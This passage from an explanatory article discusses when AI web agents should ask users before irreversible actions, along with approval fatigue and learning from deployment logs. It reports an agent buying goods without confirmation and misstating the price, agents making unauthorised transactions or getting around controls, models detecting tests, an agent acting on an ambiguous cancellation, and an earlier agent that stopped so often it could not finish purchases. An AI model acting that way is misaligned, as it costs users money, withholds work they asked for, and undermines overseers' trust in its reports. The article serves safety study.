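Stopping at the right moment can also be part of the task itself. The Fara-1.5 agents learned this entirely from recordings. Awadallah and colleagues define a *critical point* as a step at which the agent should consult the user before acting, and they classify each task by three questions:

1. Has the user authorised the irreversible step?
2. Has the user given all the details of the task, such as dates?
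3. Has the user supplied the personal information that the site requires?

The answers produce eight types of task. If the user asks for the Lisbon room without giving a guest's name or permission to book, the agent should fill in what it knows, ask for the name, and ask for permission before it presses "Book". If the user has supplied everything and written "submit it when you're done", the agent should book without stopping to ask. The earlier Fara-7B always stopped before such steps, so it could never finish a purchase.

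A judge model identifies the type from the instruction and the screenshots. The training data excludes recordings in which the agent crossed a critical point without approval, so the method needs no safety reward and no trial and error by the new agent.

The published results are hard to interpret. All three Fara-1.5 models refused all 111 harmful tasks in the WebTailBench-Refusals benchmark, but their training data included reworded tasks from that benchmark. Awadallah and colleagues give no figures for critical points.

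Permission given in advance can also cover more than the user meant. Someone who writes "submit it" may be thinking of a refundable room, but the agent may find on the last page that only a non-refundable one is available, which the user hasn't agreed to book. In Mei Lin's case, the colleague's request authorises exactly the booking that would put her at risk.

Reinforcement learning can directly reward an agent for asking before it acts. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards tool-calling agents for requesting approval before a sensitive call. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) instead uses imitation to teach a phone agent when to ask a question or hand a payment back to the user, then uses online training to teach it to recover from unexpected obstacles.

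### What developers promise

OpenAI required its first browser agent, Operator, to get explicit confirmation before making financial transactions, sending emails or deleting calendar events. The *Operator System Card* also lists tasks that the agent may not do at all, such as trading stocks. AARP reports that OpenAI kept the confirmations for Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, and trained the model to refuse bank transfers.

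The rule failed soon after Operator's release. When a *Washington Post* columnist was looking for cheap eggs, Operator bought a dozen for $31 without asking. It then gave the total as $19.68, according to NZ Herald, probably because the checkout page hid some of the fees. A user who relied on that total wouldn't have noticed the overcharge.

Newer models do better in their developers' tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. Tenten, a site for developers, cites figures from the card showing that unintended behaviour in an internal computer-use test fell from 22.0% with Sol to 2.4% with Astra. With Auto-Review, an extra safeguard outside the policy, the rates were 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra. The safeguard therefore cut Sol's rate by about four fifths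 without retraining.

OpenAI cautions that a model that never fails such tests may still be unreliable, partly because models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Given that uncertainty, it is sensible that dots and Muse still require approval for purchases.

An agent that tells the user about an ambiguity after acting has not made up for failing to ask first. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on cancellation requests that matched more than one record. In one set of attempts where Qwen3.5-27B went ahead, its final message mentioned the other match 63% of the time, but the cancellation had already gone through.

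### The price of asking

Each question takes some of the user's time and attention. If a moment of attention is worth k, a wrong action would lose L, and the chance that the action is wrong is p, then asking is worthwhile when

p · L > k,

provided that the user would catch the mistake. Suppose k is €0.20. For a non-refundable room at €150, the agent should ask if it has more than a 0.13% chance of being wrong. For a refundable booking that would take €5 worth of trouble to cancel, the threshold is 4%.

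An agent needs a reliable estimate of p to use this rule, because an agent that is confidently wrong never asks the user. Fixed rules, such as confirming every purchase, avoid this problem but produce many unnecessary questions. If one proposed payment in 200 is wrong, the user has to approve 199 correct ones for each mistake.

People who approve nearly everything may stop reading what they approve. If fatigue reduces the share of wrong payments that users catch from nine in ten to five in ten, the accident rate rises from one in 2,000 to one in 400, although the agent hasn't changed. Extra questions about harmless clicks can therefore make payments less safe by tiring the users who check them.

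Asking the user less often isn't safe by default either. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents usually let the user check only the final result. That works for a draft document, but when an agent books a hotel, the hotel may already have charged the user's card by then.

### Learning after release

A released agent gains the experience that its training lacked, with real users, current websites and real payments. The team can store this experience, retrain the agent every few weeks and test each new version before release, or it can update the policy continuously.

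Continuous updating and batch retraining are both online learning, but continuous updating exposes users to two risks that batch retraining avoids. A bad update reaches users before anyone has tested it, and if the policy tries unlikely actions in order to learn, users bear the consequences. With batch retraining, the agent adapts more slowly. If a checkout page changes overnight, the current version may have to stop using that site until the next release.

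Logs from supervised use are more useful for off-policy evaluation than most recordings because the team knows how probable each action was under its own policy. Human recordings don't provide these probabilities, which the evaluation needs. But approvals bias the logs as evidence of which actions work.

Suppose the agent proposes clicking "Pay now and save 10%" to 100 users. Sixty approve because they have the company contract that makes every rate refundable, and the other 40 refuse. All 60 payments turn out well, so a log of completed actions shows a 100% success rate for the button. If the team trained on that log and then removed the approval step, the agent would make the wrong payment for 40 out of every 100 users. Counting refusals as failures gives the correct rate of 60%, so the team has to keep the refused proposals in the log too.

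Refusals and approvals are imperfect labels. A user may refuse a good booking because their plans have changed, or approve a bad one because they are tired. If users miss half of the wrong payments, the log records that half as approved. Using approval as the reward would also reinforce any wording that gets a yes, including a question that leaves out the cancellation terms.

The logs can also contain private data. Screenshots from a signed-in browser can show emails, addresses and bookings, including those of people who never chose to use the agent. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* asks what happens to the data of a user's family or employer when an agent can read it. A team can easily delete a screenshot from its logs, but a model trained on it may retain some of the content. This is somewhat easier to fix when the model is trained in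 batches rather than updated continuously, because the team can record which logs went into each version and retrain without the deleted screenshot.
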